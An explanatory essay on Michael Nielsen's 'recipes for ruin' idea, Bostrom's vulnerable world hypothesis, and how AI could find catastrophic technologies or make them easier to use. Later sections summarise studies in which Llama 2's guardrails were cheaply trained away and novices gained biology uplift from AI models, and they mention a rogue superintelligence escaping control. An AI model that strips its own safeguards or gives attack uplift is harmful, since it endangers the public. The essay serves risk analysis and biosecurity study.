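# Michael Nielsen's "recipes for ruin" argument and what it means for open science

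## What Nielsen means by a recipe for ruin

A recipe for ruin is a simple, inexpensive, easy-to-follow procedure by which an individual or small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. No one knows of such a procedure today. The physicist Michael Nielsen introduced the term in 2023 to ask whether continued scientific progress will eventually lead people to discover one. If so, the case for pursuing science as fast and as openly as possible, which Nielsen had spent much of his career making, needs to be reconsidered.

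Nielsen wrote *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* (2000), the standard textbook on quantum computing, with Isaac Chuang. His *Reinventing Discovery* (2011) advocated open science, the practice of sharing papers, data and methods freely, and by his own account helped make the phrase known worldwide. He later wrote a free online book about neural networks and, with Kanjun Qiu, a short book on how to improve scientific institutions. In *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, Nielsen (2023) says that nearly all his work has centred on how to accelerate science and technology, but that over the previous year he had begun to doubt "whether accelerating science and technology is a good idea at all". This doubt led him to consider changing careers and taking the neural networks book offline, a step he decided was reflexive and short-sighted. His website, *Michael Nielsen's notebook*,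 now lists existential risks first among his subjects and open science among his past ones.

Nielsen has developed the idea in six texts. The term first appears in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (September 2023), which he wrote as an imaginary interview because an essay would have implied more confidence than he had. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, means a system that can rapidly learn to far outperform intelligent humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The remarks on his creative interests followed in November, and *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), his working notes on a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, followed in December. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), published a year later, gives the fullest definition. The last two texts are talks, *ASI existential risk* (April 2025) and *Which Future?*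 (published in February 2026).

### The conditions in the definition

In the 2024 essay, Nielsen asks whether we will ever discover a simple, inexpensive recipe that people "with a typical education and typical resources" can follow and that will do catastrophic damage to humanity. Each of these conditions narrows the definition in a different way.

A recipe for ruin is simple in the sense that it is easy to follow once someone has written it down, even if discovering it might take a century of physics. In the November 2023 remarks, Nielsen speaks of technologies that individuals could make if they "merely have the right knowledge". Because knowledge is all these individuals lack, his argument about weapons is also about publishing.

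In his September 2023 notes, Nielsen discusses cheapness using specific numbers. He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could build a device that destroys the world, without arousing any security concerns. He then asks instead for the minimum cost at which the teenager could do it, which changes the answer from a yes or no to a dollar amount. A world where that amount is $10,000 is in much more trouble than one where it is $10 billion, and there is no obvious point between those amounts where a recipe for ruin stops being one.

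Leaders of the great powers have long been able to wreck civilisation, and Nielsen regards this as a major danger. He still restricts his definition to ordinary people, leaving out these leaders and the very rich, because his subject is what happens when a much larger group acquires a comparable power.

The amount of damage that counts as ruin is the least settled part of the definition. In September 2023 the oracle's device destroys the entire world. Two months later the threshold is a threat to civilisation, and in the December notes a recipe could end humanity "or at least wreak catastrophic world-changing damage". The 2024 essay refers to "catastrophic damage to humanity" and, in a shorter version, "catastrophic risk". In the 2025 talk Nielsen asks about a technology capable of ending humanity, or of killing more than 90% of people. By 2026 the recipes are only technologies that would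 end humanity. The threshold has therefore fallen and then risen again. A cheap pathogen that killed one person in ten, some 800 million people, would count as ruin under the 2024 wording but not under the later two. Nielsen defends some of this looseness in the 2025 talk by arguing that catastrophic and existential risks shade into each other and that much the same analysis applies to both. That is fair up to a point, but a reason to expect a recipe for killing hundreds of millions is not enough reason to expect one for killing everybody.

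In the December 2023 notes, Nielsen adds that recipes are "near ungovernable". He drops the phrase from his later short definitions, but a similar idea was there from the start, in the oracle question's proviso about security concerns. If the ingredients are common and the work looks ordinary, the police have nothing to notice. A cheap, simple procedure that needed one rare, easily tracked material would be much less frightening.

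### Bostrom's hypothesis and his black balls

The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed this possibility before Nielsen, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

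Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis is, informally, that the urn holds at least one black ball. More precisely, it is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

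The semi-anarchic default condition describes the world roughly as it is, and it has three parts:

- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is limited. No reliable mechanism exists for solving worldwide coordination problems, above all where states see vital security interests at stake.
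- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

A recipe for ruin fits this picture because someone in the residual would want to use it, and the gap in policing would let them. Since the damage would cross borders, good policing in one country would protect nobody if a neighboring country had none.

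But black balls also include dangers other than recipes. Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types, and only Type-1, or "easy nukes", involves mass destruction becoming easy for individuals and small groups. The other three don't require a cheap procedure that a private person could carry out. In "safe first strike", the danger comes from powerful states, because technology has given a decisive advantage to whoever attacks first. In "worse global warming", it comes from millions of people who each do a little harm for ordinary reasons. In "surprising strangelets", named after a hypothetical accident in a physics experiment, a technology carries a hidden risk and its inventors destroy civilisation by mistake.

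Even within Type-1 the match is imperfect, because Bostrom lets greater ease make up for less destructiveness. He doubts that there would be a civilisational vulnerability if five semi-skilled people, working for a year, could make one small nuclear device, but he thinks there would be if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. A bomb that destroys only one city also qualifies if anybody can make it, since among billions of people hundreds would probably try. Nielsen's definition, by contrast, covers only one person or group following the recipe once. In the 2025 talk Nielsen includes easy nuclear weapons among his candidate recipes, but he concedes that they are not directly an existential risk, and the catastrophe he describes comes from escalation into a larger nuclear war.

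Nielsen has been inconsistent about how his question relates to Bostrom's. In the main text of his 2025 talk, he treats the existence of a recipe for ruin as the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. He corrects this in a postscript of June 2025, where he says that Bostrom's version needs only some technology, possibly an expensive and difficult one, so his own is "slightly different and more extreme". In the 2026 talk, he equates the two again. The correction is right, because Bostrom's hypothesis could be true without any recipe for ruin, if states were to destroy one another, and could be false even if a recipe is physically possible, provided nobody ever finds it.

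In his December 2023 notes, Nielsen proposes a Friendly World Hypothesis as a counterpart to Bostrom's hypothesis. Under it, humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. Nielsen says he implicitly believed this for most of his life. He offers it as a "very rough" converse and deliberately not as a strict logical negation, because he prefers two positions that are interesting in themselves, with a continuum between them. The two hypotheses also differ in the harm they cover, since Bostrom's is about devastation, with a threshold of 15% dead, while Nielsen's is about civilisation being extinguished. Technology that was almost certain to kill a fifth of humanity, but also almost certain to leave the rest with a working civilisation, would make the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense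 and leave it friendly in Nielsen's.

### Why "recipe", and what the word hides

Nielsen explains in a footnote to the 2024 essay why he uses a separate term. He admires Bostrom's paper but finds the urn metaphor "misleading in several ways", which he does not list. He also distrusts his own motives, because he developed his analysis independently but later, and he notes that people naturally insist on their own vocabulary, often to no good purpose. Judging by his other remarks, one likely objection is that an urn suggests blind draws, whereas Nielsen holds that most possible technologies will never be invented and that institutions and ideas influence which ones are.

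Nielsen grants that Bostrom's image is better in one respect. "Recipe for ruin" sounds like a distinct category, but in practice technologies run along a spectrum from less to more dangerous, which shades of grey capture well. Both terms are also flawed because they make danger sound like a property of the technology alone. Nielsen says it also depends on the surrounding environment and on the order in which people develop the technology tree. This tree is the branching set of possible inventions, in which each opens the way to others. The consequences of an effective missile shield, for example, depend on whether it arrives before or after many countries have intercontinental missiles.

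By 2026, Nielsen preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is vulnerable. He sketches an answer by date, in which the oracle's minimum price falls over time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, he argues, bioengineering has plausibly brought world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost.

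Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin dominant if it is extremely difficult to defend against, whatever the environment and whatever other technologies exist. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the surface of the Earth. He thinks this is logically possible but implausible, and he doesn't worry about it. He is more worried about "grey goo", tiny self-replicating things that spread and transform the world around them, because he considers an easily made and hard-to-stop version plausible. A society may be able to protect itself from other recipes by changing its circumstances, for example by developing a vaccine or a shield. He suggests that the only protection against a dominant recipe is probably to avoid the branches of science that lead to it.

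### Four test cases

Nielsen uses the hydrogen bomb as a point of comparison, and wonders whether people will one day find something much more destructive that is also far easier to build. The bomb itself is not a recipe for ruin because it is too expensive, it would be hard to build unnoticed, and a single one would destroy a city rather than humanity. Even the earlier atomic bomb took the Manhattan Project, whose cost Nielsen puts at more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, and the fissile material is still hard to make and under fairly tight state control.

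Nielsen's standard example of a hypothetical recipe for ruin is Ice-9, a fictional form of water from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-9 is solid at room temperature and acts as a seed crystal, so any ordinary water it touches freezes into more Ice-9. If salt did not interfere, a speck that reached the sea would freeze the world's oceans, and most life on Earth would die. The idea came from the Nobel-winning chemist Irving Langmuir and reached Vonnegut through his brother Bernard. As far as anyone knows, no such substance can be made. Ice-9 interests Nielsen because the catastrophe needs no large source of energy. The crystal only rearranges matter into another form with similar energy, and each newly frozen patch continues the process, so the size of the disaster does not depend on the effort of the person who starts it. Ice-9 would count as a recipe for ruin only if it were also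 easy to make, which it would not be if the first speck required a billion-dollar laboratory.

Whether instructions for making a pathogen are a recipe for ruin can change even if the instructions don't. An infection that devastates one population may do little harm in another that already has immunity. Nielsen's example is weaponised smallpox, and he adds that the danger also depends on how ready a society is to make and deliver vaccines and on how much people trust public health authorities. The same instructions could therefore be a recipe for ruin in one decade and a containable crime in another. A containable pathogen could also become ruinous if immunity fades.

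The remaining case is a rogue ASI, a superintelligent system that has escaped human control. In the 2024 essay, Nielsen excludes a very large system from his recipes for ruin solely because of its expense, however much harm it might do. He would include a system that runs on modest hardware from a simple recipe, "maybe just some Python code and weights" (weights are the numbers a model acquires in training), if it went out of control and no defence could stop it. Someone might follow such a recipe out of curiosity or for profit, without wanting ruin, which puts the case closer to Bostrom's accidents than to his apocalyptic residual.

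Nielsen later uses the term more loosely. In the 2025 postscript, he admits that he had called rogue ASI a recipe for ruin to be brief. He writes that the first such system will probably be extremely expensive, but that if an expensive one is possible, cheap ones are likely to follow. In 2026 he again describes ASI as "a kind of recipe for ruin", this time without the caveat, although ASI meets his 2024 definition only once it becomes cheap.

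## Could such a recipe exist?

Nielsen asks his readers to set AI aside when he asks the all-knowing oracle whether the teenager with $10,000 could destroy the world. The answer depends only on the laws of physics and on what people can do with today's technology. Nielsen starts there because arguments about AI risk often stall at the outset, when one side credits a future ASI with godlike powers and the other side doesn't believe in them. The oracle is godlike by definition, which avoids that dispute and lets him ask first whether a recipe for ruin is possible at all, and only then whether an ASI could find it. Someone might reasonably answer yes to the first question and no to the second, because even a very capable ASI could fall far short of knowing everything.

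Nielsen also asks the oracle stranger questions. Is there an arrangement of 1,000 protons, neutrons and electrons that would destroy the world? Is there a state of a single electron that would? He imagines firing one electron at the Earth with an energy of a trillion trillion trillion trillion trillion electron volts, roughly what the sun gives off in 13 million years. When he asked on Twitter what would happen, even people with relevant physics expertise disagreed, perhaps because a good answer needs a theory of quantum gravity. Nielsen admits that so much energy seems a bit like cheating, so he asks again with a limit of a million electron volts, a minute amount.

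### Energy

The obvious objection to this last version is that destruction on that scale takes more energy than a teenager can afford. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, $10,000 buys 200,000 kilowatt-hours, equivalent to about 170 tonnes of TNT. That could wreck part of a town, but nowhere near the world.

Nielsen replies that some processes draw energy from their surroundings once they start. A match supplies almost none of the energy in a forest fire. About 2.4 billion years ago, some cyanobacteria evolved the modern form of photosynthesis, which uses sunlight and releases oxygen. Oxygen slowly built up in the atmosphere and very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth. Nielsen adds that if the air held much more oxygen, fire itself might come close to being a recipe for ruin.

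This answers the usual form of the objection, but not a narrower one. A cheap recipe needs energy that is already spread through the environment and that nothing has yet tapped in the harmful way. Physicists have checked one candidate, the atmosphere. Nielsen recounts that in 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller investigated whether a hydrogen bomb could ignite it in a self-sustaining reaction, and correctly concluded that it could not.

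Nuclear weapons also release energy that is already there, stored in atomic nuclei. Their makers don't have to buy that energy, so a bomb can cost less than the same amount of energy as electricity. Nielsen compares the two costs in his December 2023 notes. A kilotonne of explosive yield is about 4.2 trillion joules, or 1.2 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $58,000 at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. (Nielsen rounds more roughly and gets $50,000.) For the bomb, he cites a Brookings Institution estimate of $4.9 million, in 1996 dollars, for a B83, an American thermonuclear weapon with a yield of up to 1.2 megatonnes. That is about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars.

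Energy is therefore not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. But $8,000 per kilotonne is the price for a state that already had a nuclear industry. A newcomer couldn't start making weapons at that price, and fissile material is still very hard for anyone else to get. The arithmetic removes one reason to think cheap bombs are impossible, but gives no reason to think a cheap method exists.

### Chance

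Some people argue that if an easily triggered catastrophe were possible, nature would have triggered it by now. They make this argument about Ice-9, Vonnegut's fictional seed crystal that freezes the oceans. Water molecules have been colliding in the sea for billions of years, so if they could form such a crystal, they would already have done so, and humans would not exist.

Nielsen finds this somewhat reassuring, since it makes Ice-9 unlikely to appear by accident in the next thousand years. But it is much weaker evidence about what someone could design, because the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a dangerous structure had 100 parts, each in one of ten positions, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements. If the oceans had produced a trillion new arrangements per second for each of their roughly 5 × 10⁴⁶ water molecules since the Earth formed,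 they would have covered about one part in a trillion trillion of these. Someone who understood water deeply would instead concentrate on the few kinds of arrangement that looked promising, and Nielsen points out that dangerous new weapons usually come from such directed searches.

The reply is sound, but it weakens his wider case. A space too large for accidents to explore is also hard for people to explore, and Nielsen believes that most possible technologies will never be discovered. Understanding helps only if there is a recipe to find, and he says he doesn't mean to suggest that easy nuclear weapons or destabilising states of matter are likely to be possible. The chance argument also still largely holds for the simplest recipes, with a few common ingredients and steps, because accidents and curious people have already tried many of them.

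Our survival is also weaker evidence against such a recipe than it seems, since nobody would be left to observe a planet where one had killed everyone. Nielsen makes a similar point about fire, noting that if enormous firestorms were common, humans probably wouldn't exist to notice. But this reasoning applies only to catastrophes that leave no observers. A cheap recipe that killed a tenth of humanity would have left plenty of witnesses, and there is no historical record of one.

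### Surprise

Nielsen uses an imaginary planet to illustrate how such a danger could exist without scientists having seen any sign of it. The planet has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and widespread sands made of magnesium, with a thin layer of magnesium oxide that coats each grain and keeps it stable. Because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, the inhabitants have never seen a fire. Then somebody learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium ignites and burns hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide, which supplies more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the planet. The inhabitants had no reason to suspect that their world was vulnerable before this discovery, which made it possible for anyone to destroy it.

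Nielsen admits that he did only a few basic sanity checks on the chemistry, not detailed calculations. (In a 2024 footnote, he describes the sands as magnesium oxide, which must be a slip, because that is what remains after magnesium burns.) He also doesn't explain where so much unburnt metal came from or, to answer the argument from chance, why lightning or a meteorite didn't light it long before anyone evolved. Still, the example only needs to be coherent to show that a civilisation could live beside a recipe for ruin without noticing.

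Nielsen gives a real case of an expert missing a danger. Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. He had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy in Annapolis and knew the navy's weapons well. Nielsen thinks the bomb really was implausible to anyone without the new physics, since it consisted of two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry, that would destroy a city if brought together fast enough. But the physicists who knew the new physics were not surprised. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein had already gone to President Roosevelt with detailed claims about which materials would undergo fission and how the reaction would run away. Leahy's mistake shows that experts in an older field can miss a danger that specialists in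 the relevant field foresee.

The Castle Bravo test is a better example because the specialists were wrong. In 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll. Nielsen explains in his 2026 talk that its fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7, and that the designers expected only the lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion. The lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, far faster than they expected. The bomb yielded 15 megatonnes, two and a half to three times the expected yield, which Nielsen gives as 5 megatonnes in 2023 and 6 in 2026. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. However, the designers had underestimated a device that they already knew was enormously destructive and that only a great power could build, which is some way from discovering that something cheap and seemingly harmless can end the world.

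### The persuasion paradoxes

Nielsen thinks that the arguments on both sides of the debate about existential risk from ASI are weak, and that this is mostly because the subject is so difficult. He gives three reasons, which he calls persuasion paradoxes:

- The most direct way to show that a catastrophe is possible is to describe in convincing detail how to cause it, which makes it more likely to happen.
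- A strong enough argument that a catastrophe is coming will change what people do, and so help to prevent it.
- Any route to catastrophe that people can already describe in detail doesn't need a superhuman intelligence to find it.

The point about superhuman intelligence doesn't affect the oracle's question, which is about what is possible, not who could discover it. The point about prevention is weaker than it looks. In one of Nielsen's examples, climate change, better evidence has helped drive the growth of renewable energy, and sceptics can still examine that evidence.

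A more serious problem is that giving details can be dangerous. Nielsen complained in 2024 that sceptics ask for a scenario and then for more and more detail, until only a workable plan to destroy the world would satisfy them. Nobody should provide such a plan, but a lot of less complete evidence is still useful. The 1946 study examined a world-ending reaction closely, and because it concluded that the reaction would not happen, it gave nobody a weapon. Szilard and Einstein made their detailed case privately to a government.

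If people who knew of a recipe would keep quiet about it, we should expect to hear nothing whether or not recipes exist. The lack of concrete scenarios is therefore poor evidence against recipes, as Nielsen says in a footnote, although it would be a reasonable argument against a threat such as meteor strikes. It is also no evidence for them. The paradoxes explain why the evidence is thin, but they don't replace it, and anyone who treated the missing details as a sign of hidden danger would be making the claim impossible to refute. Nielsen doesn't do this, but he accepts that the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is not empirically testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He thinks people can still judge how plausible it is from what they know about fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

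### Training and intuition

Those judgements differ enormously, and Nielsen believes they follow people's professional training. Physicists, chemists and biologists with a sense of history have repeatedly seen simple rules produce things nobody expected, such as superfluidity and nuclear chain reactions. He says quite a few of the imaginative scientists he has talked to, though not all, find recipes for ruin plausible. Economists, he suspects, have much less feeling for how much undiscovered potential matter holds. Others won't consider the question at all, and he gives the programmer John Carmack as an example. He thinks Carmack is too honest for motivated reasoning to be likely, so he attributes the refusal to different intuitions.

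This impression comes from conversations, not a survey. Even if it is accurate, we still don't know whose intuitions to trust. Physicists know a great deal about what matter can do, but a recipe for ruin must also be cheap, and ordinary people must be able to get the ingredients and make the procedure work. Those are partly questions of economics and engineering, and Nielsen grants that physicists and chemists often have poor intuitions about scarcity.

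### The sceptics

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 reply to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson noted that many people in technology believe small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, computer hacking and so on. He had yet to see a data series that showed this for any of them. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago, and Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks. Sandberg had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons, which rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were about level with the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

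The security expert Bruce Schneier takes the opposite view in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (2017). He argues that a single attacker or small group can now cause more destruction than before, and that averages are misleading because the danger comes from the most extreme person with the most extreme technology. Schneier is right that averages are the wrong thing to measure, but Sandberg was looking at small actors specifically. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with money, technical skill and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, provides mixed evidence. It injured thousands of people, but Nielsen says it credibly aimed to make enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill hundreds of millions.

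Hanson's objection undermines one reason for expecting recipes for ruin. Nielsen illustrates his worry with a rising curve, which he calls heuristic, of the harm that individuals can do. If the data show no such rise, he can't extend the curve to argue that recipes are likely, and has to rely on the possibility of a sudden jump. The objection doesn't show that recipes are impossible, since a graph of explosives up to 1938 would not have predicted the atomic bomb.

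The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the quantum theory of computation, is more optimistic for a different reason. In an interview with Sam Harris, *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), he argues that anything the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable with the right knowledge. He told John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that "all evils are due to lack of knowledge". But his claim about what is achievable can't rule out recipes for ruin, because it applies to weapons as well as defences. If physics permits a cheap doomsday device, someone with the right knowledge can build it. Deutsch accepts that survival isn't guaranteed and that knowledge might "need only be misused once" to end the human project. He also agrees with Harris that on an island with no metal, there may be no way to save someone with appendicitis, however much the people there know. Similarly,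 a defence against a recipe for ruin could be possible in principle but not available in time.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also relies on defences. In the comments, the essayist argues that whether a protective technology cancels out a dangerous one depends on their relative costs, so a virus that costs $5 per infection might require a vaccine that costs $1 per dose. A commenter replies that discovering a defence is not the same as deploying it. An attacker may need to succeed only once, while some defences have to work everywhere, all the time. The essayist doubts that any technology is incompatible with civilisation in all contexts but concedes that he can't prove it.

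Other work treats the question as open to investigation. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), the astronomer Milan Ćirković considers Bostrom's hypothesis worth serious discussion and proposes a map of the technology tree that would locate dangers in advance. Such a map would be much better evidence than intuition, but one precise enough to settle whether a recipe exists might also show people where to look for it.

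### From possible to likely

None of the objections proves that recipes for ruin are impossible, and Nielsen's replies to them are mostly good. But the replies show only that such recipes haven't been ruled out, and he has come to believe that their discovery is likely. In November 2023 he wrote that such technologies "may be discovered". By December 2024 he thought they were "likely to one day be discovered" if discovery continues under existing institutions, and in 2026 he called it "very likely" that ASI would find them.

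How plausible such a recipe is depends on its kind. For a new phase of water or a cheap antimatter bomb, there is little evidence beyond the general lesson that nature is full of surprises. The case is stronger for engineered pandemics, because pathogens already exist, spread by themselves, and have killed enormous numbers of people without anyone designing them. It is uncertain how much worse a designed pathogen could be, and how easily an ordinary person could make one.

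Deutsch would object to the word "likely" in either case. According to *David Deutsch on How to Think About the Future*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he holds that probabilities don't apply to a future that depends on ideas nobody has had yet. If he is right, the objection applies equally to the Friendly World Hypothesis, which calls such a catastrophe extremely unlikely.

Nielsen acknowledges that he reaches "likely" by intuition. In the 2024 essay he agrees that demanding a detailed argument for a claimed threat is reasonable, but he declines to give one because it "would require conveying an entire culture". He then assumes that ASI will probably speed up the discovery of recipes for ruin, and warns that readers who can't accept this even for the sake of argument won't find much of interest in the rest of the essay.

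## How AI could find recipes and put them in more hands

AI could bring about a recipe for ruin by discovering a procedure that nobody knows, or by making a known but difficult one easy enough for ordinary people to carry out. Discovery matters most for dangers like Ice-9, where the missing piece is an idea. Making procedures easier matters most for pathogens, because trained biologists can already do much that other people can't. Nielsen expects ASI to do both. In his 2025 talk, he says it may quickly uncover recipes that people would have taken centuries to find, if they found them at all, and that it will greatly reduce the expertise and resources needed to work on dangerous viruses.

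In that case, Nielsen wrote in September 2023, humanity would be relying on four hopes:

- No recipe for ruin exists.
- If one exists, ASI can't find it.
- If ASI finds it, guardrails keep people from learning it. (Guardrails are the training and filters that make an AI model refuse dangerous requests.)
- If people get past the guardrails, nobody who learns the recipe is both willing and able to use it.

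Nielsen strongly doubts all four hopes. But any one of them would be enough to prevent the catastrophe, so someone can doubt each one without expecting all four to fail. If each had a 50% chance of failing once the ones before it had failed, the chance of all four failing would be about 6%. These odds are only an illustration, and they may understate the chance that the later hopes fail, because an AI system good enough to find a recipe is probably also good at explaining it to a beginner.

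### Finding a recipe

In the same notes, Nielsen describes three barriers that would slow down even an ASI. The intellectual barrier is that some ideas, such as many mathematical proofs, are very hard to think of even when they are easy to check. The resource barrier is that some discoveries need expensive equipment. Clever as they were, physicists still had to build an enormous particle accelerator to find the Higgs boson. The experimental barrier is that some facts can only be observed. Even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, nobody could deduce that human bodies use DNA, RNA and ribosomes, because this depends on accidents of evolution.

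Nielsen therefore predicts that ASI will do best in fields that already have accurate theories, and worst in fields such as medicine, psychology and climate science, where the answer depends on facts that someone has to observe. His examples of discovery by thought include public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. It was implicit in existing ideas about computation. He admits that the boundary between problems that thought can solve and those that need observation is blurred. He once wrote on Twitter that a superintelligence in 1800 couldn't have worked out nuclear weapons by thought alone. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the sun was enough of a clue, since nothing known at the time could explain the source of its energy.

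A mathematical result from 2026 fits the prediction well. The Jacobian conjecture is that if a polynomial map stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere (more exactly, if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant), another polynomial map will undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved the conjecture in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

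This supports Nielsen's reply to the argument from chance, because a directed search succeeded where a blind one would almost certainly have failed. But finding the counterexample meant overcoming only the intellectual barrier. Anyone can check it with algebra, which could not confirm that a newly designed virus would spread between people.

Laboratory biology still depends more on people. In 2026, scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported on AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the instruments. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals. Interpreting results is also hard, because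 real experiments often fail or produce ambiguous images. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced a test of 100 routine tasks of this kind. OpenAI's newest models had improved on it but still fell short in places.

Past observations can replace some new experiments. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, learned from public data that biologists had spent decades collecting. Nielsen suspects that such systems may already be finding new principles of protein design. Even so, his prediction implies that the recipes an ASI could most easily find by reasoning are the least plausible ones, such as new states of matter. This is awkward for his wider argument, because engineered pandemics are in a field where experiments still matter a great deal.

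### Keeping it from people

Developers could train an AI system not to reveal any recipe it finds, but Nielsen argues that this protection is inherently unstable. Developers who want a model to understand reality have a fixed target, while guardrails depend on people agreeing about which truths are too dangerous to share, and armies, companies and open-source groups will disagree. This makes unrestricted systems easier to build than restricted ones. Even if the first artificial superintelligence were perfectly safe, other people would use the ideas behind it to build less safe systems, and falling computing costs would help them. In the 2023 notes, he compares an elaborate safety scheme to a soup with 123 ingredients that becomes poisonous if the cook gets any of them slightly wrong.

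Nielsen's main example in the 2026 talk is Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences from the Arc Institute, a research organisation. Its developers trained it on data that excluded all viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, so it is extremely bad at generating human viruses. Nielsen thinks further training would almost certainly remove this protection, and the developers warn that it might. People also have good reasons to remove it, because some gene therapies use modified viruses to carry genes into human cells.

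In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models...*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a language model's guardrails are removed. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt was the senior researcher. They asked 17 people to pretend to be terrorists and find out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus, one that would probably not cause a pandemic today because people have immunity to its descendants. Each participant questioned two versions of Llama 2, a language model whose trained parameters Meta had published. One had its original guardrails, and a developer had retrained the other to remove them for about $200. The guarded version refused almost all openly malicious requests, while the unguarded one nearly always tried to help. Nobody put together a complete plan in the one to three hours available, although one person came very close.

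Every participant used both versions and could search the web. No comparison group used the web alone, so the study can't show how much an unguarded model added to an ordinary search. It does show that guardrails were cheap to remove. The researchers said that AI models had arguably not yet become too dangerous to release in this way, but that future ones would.

Models with intact guardrails also give out a lot of potentially dangerous information. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to several leading models from 2025, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be used dangerously. However, they were answering test questions, not openly asking for help with an attack. Companies have other protections besides refusals. Some are limiting how quickly the public gets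 AI agents that can use biological tools, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

Nielsen makes a good case that guardrails won't last forever, but they can still be useful if they delay access long enough for people to build other defences. He accepts that they may cause a brief delay, and their usefulness depends largely on how long it lasts.

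### Following the instructions

A recipe for ruin is by definition easy to follow, so people's lack of skill doesn't offer much protection against it. Lack of skill can still stop people from carrying out more difficult procedures. Biologists often point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at a laboratory bench and can't easily get from a text. If AI can replace that skill, a procedure that only experts can carry out today could become a recipe for ruin.

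AI had overtaken most experts on written questions by early 2025. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Beginners who use AI gain some of this ability. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

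Zhang and colleagues also describe Anthropic's internal trials, in which Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 gave novices notable help with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. The results contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safety measures to Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues add that earlier studies of this kind were very small, some with only 8 to 10 participants.

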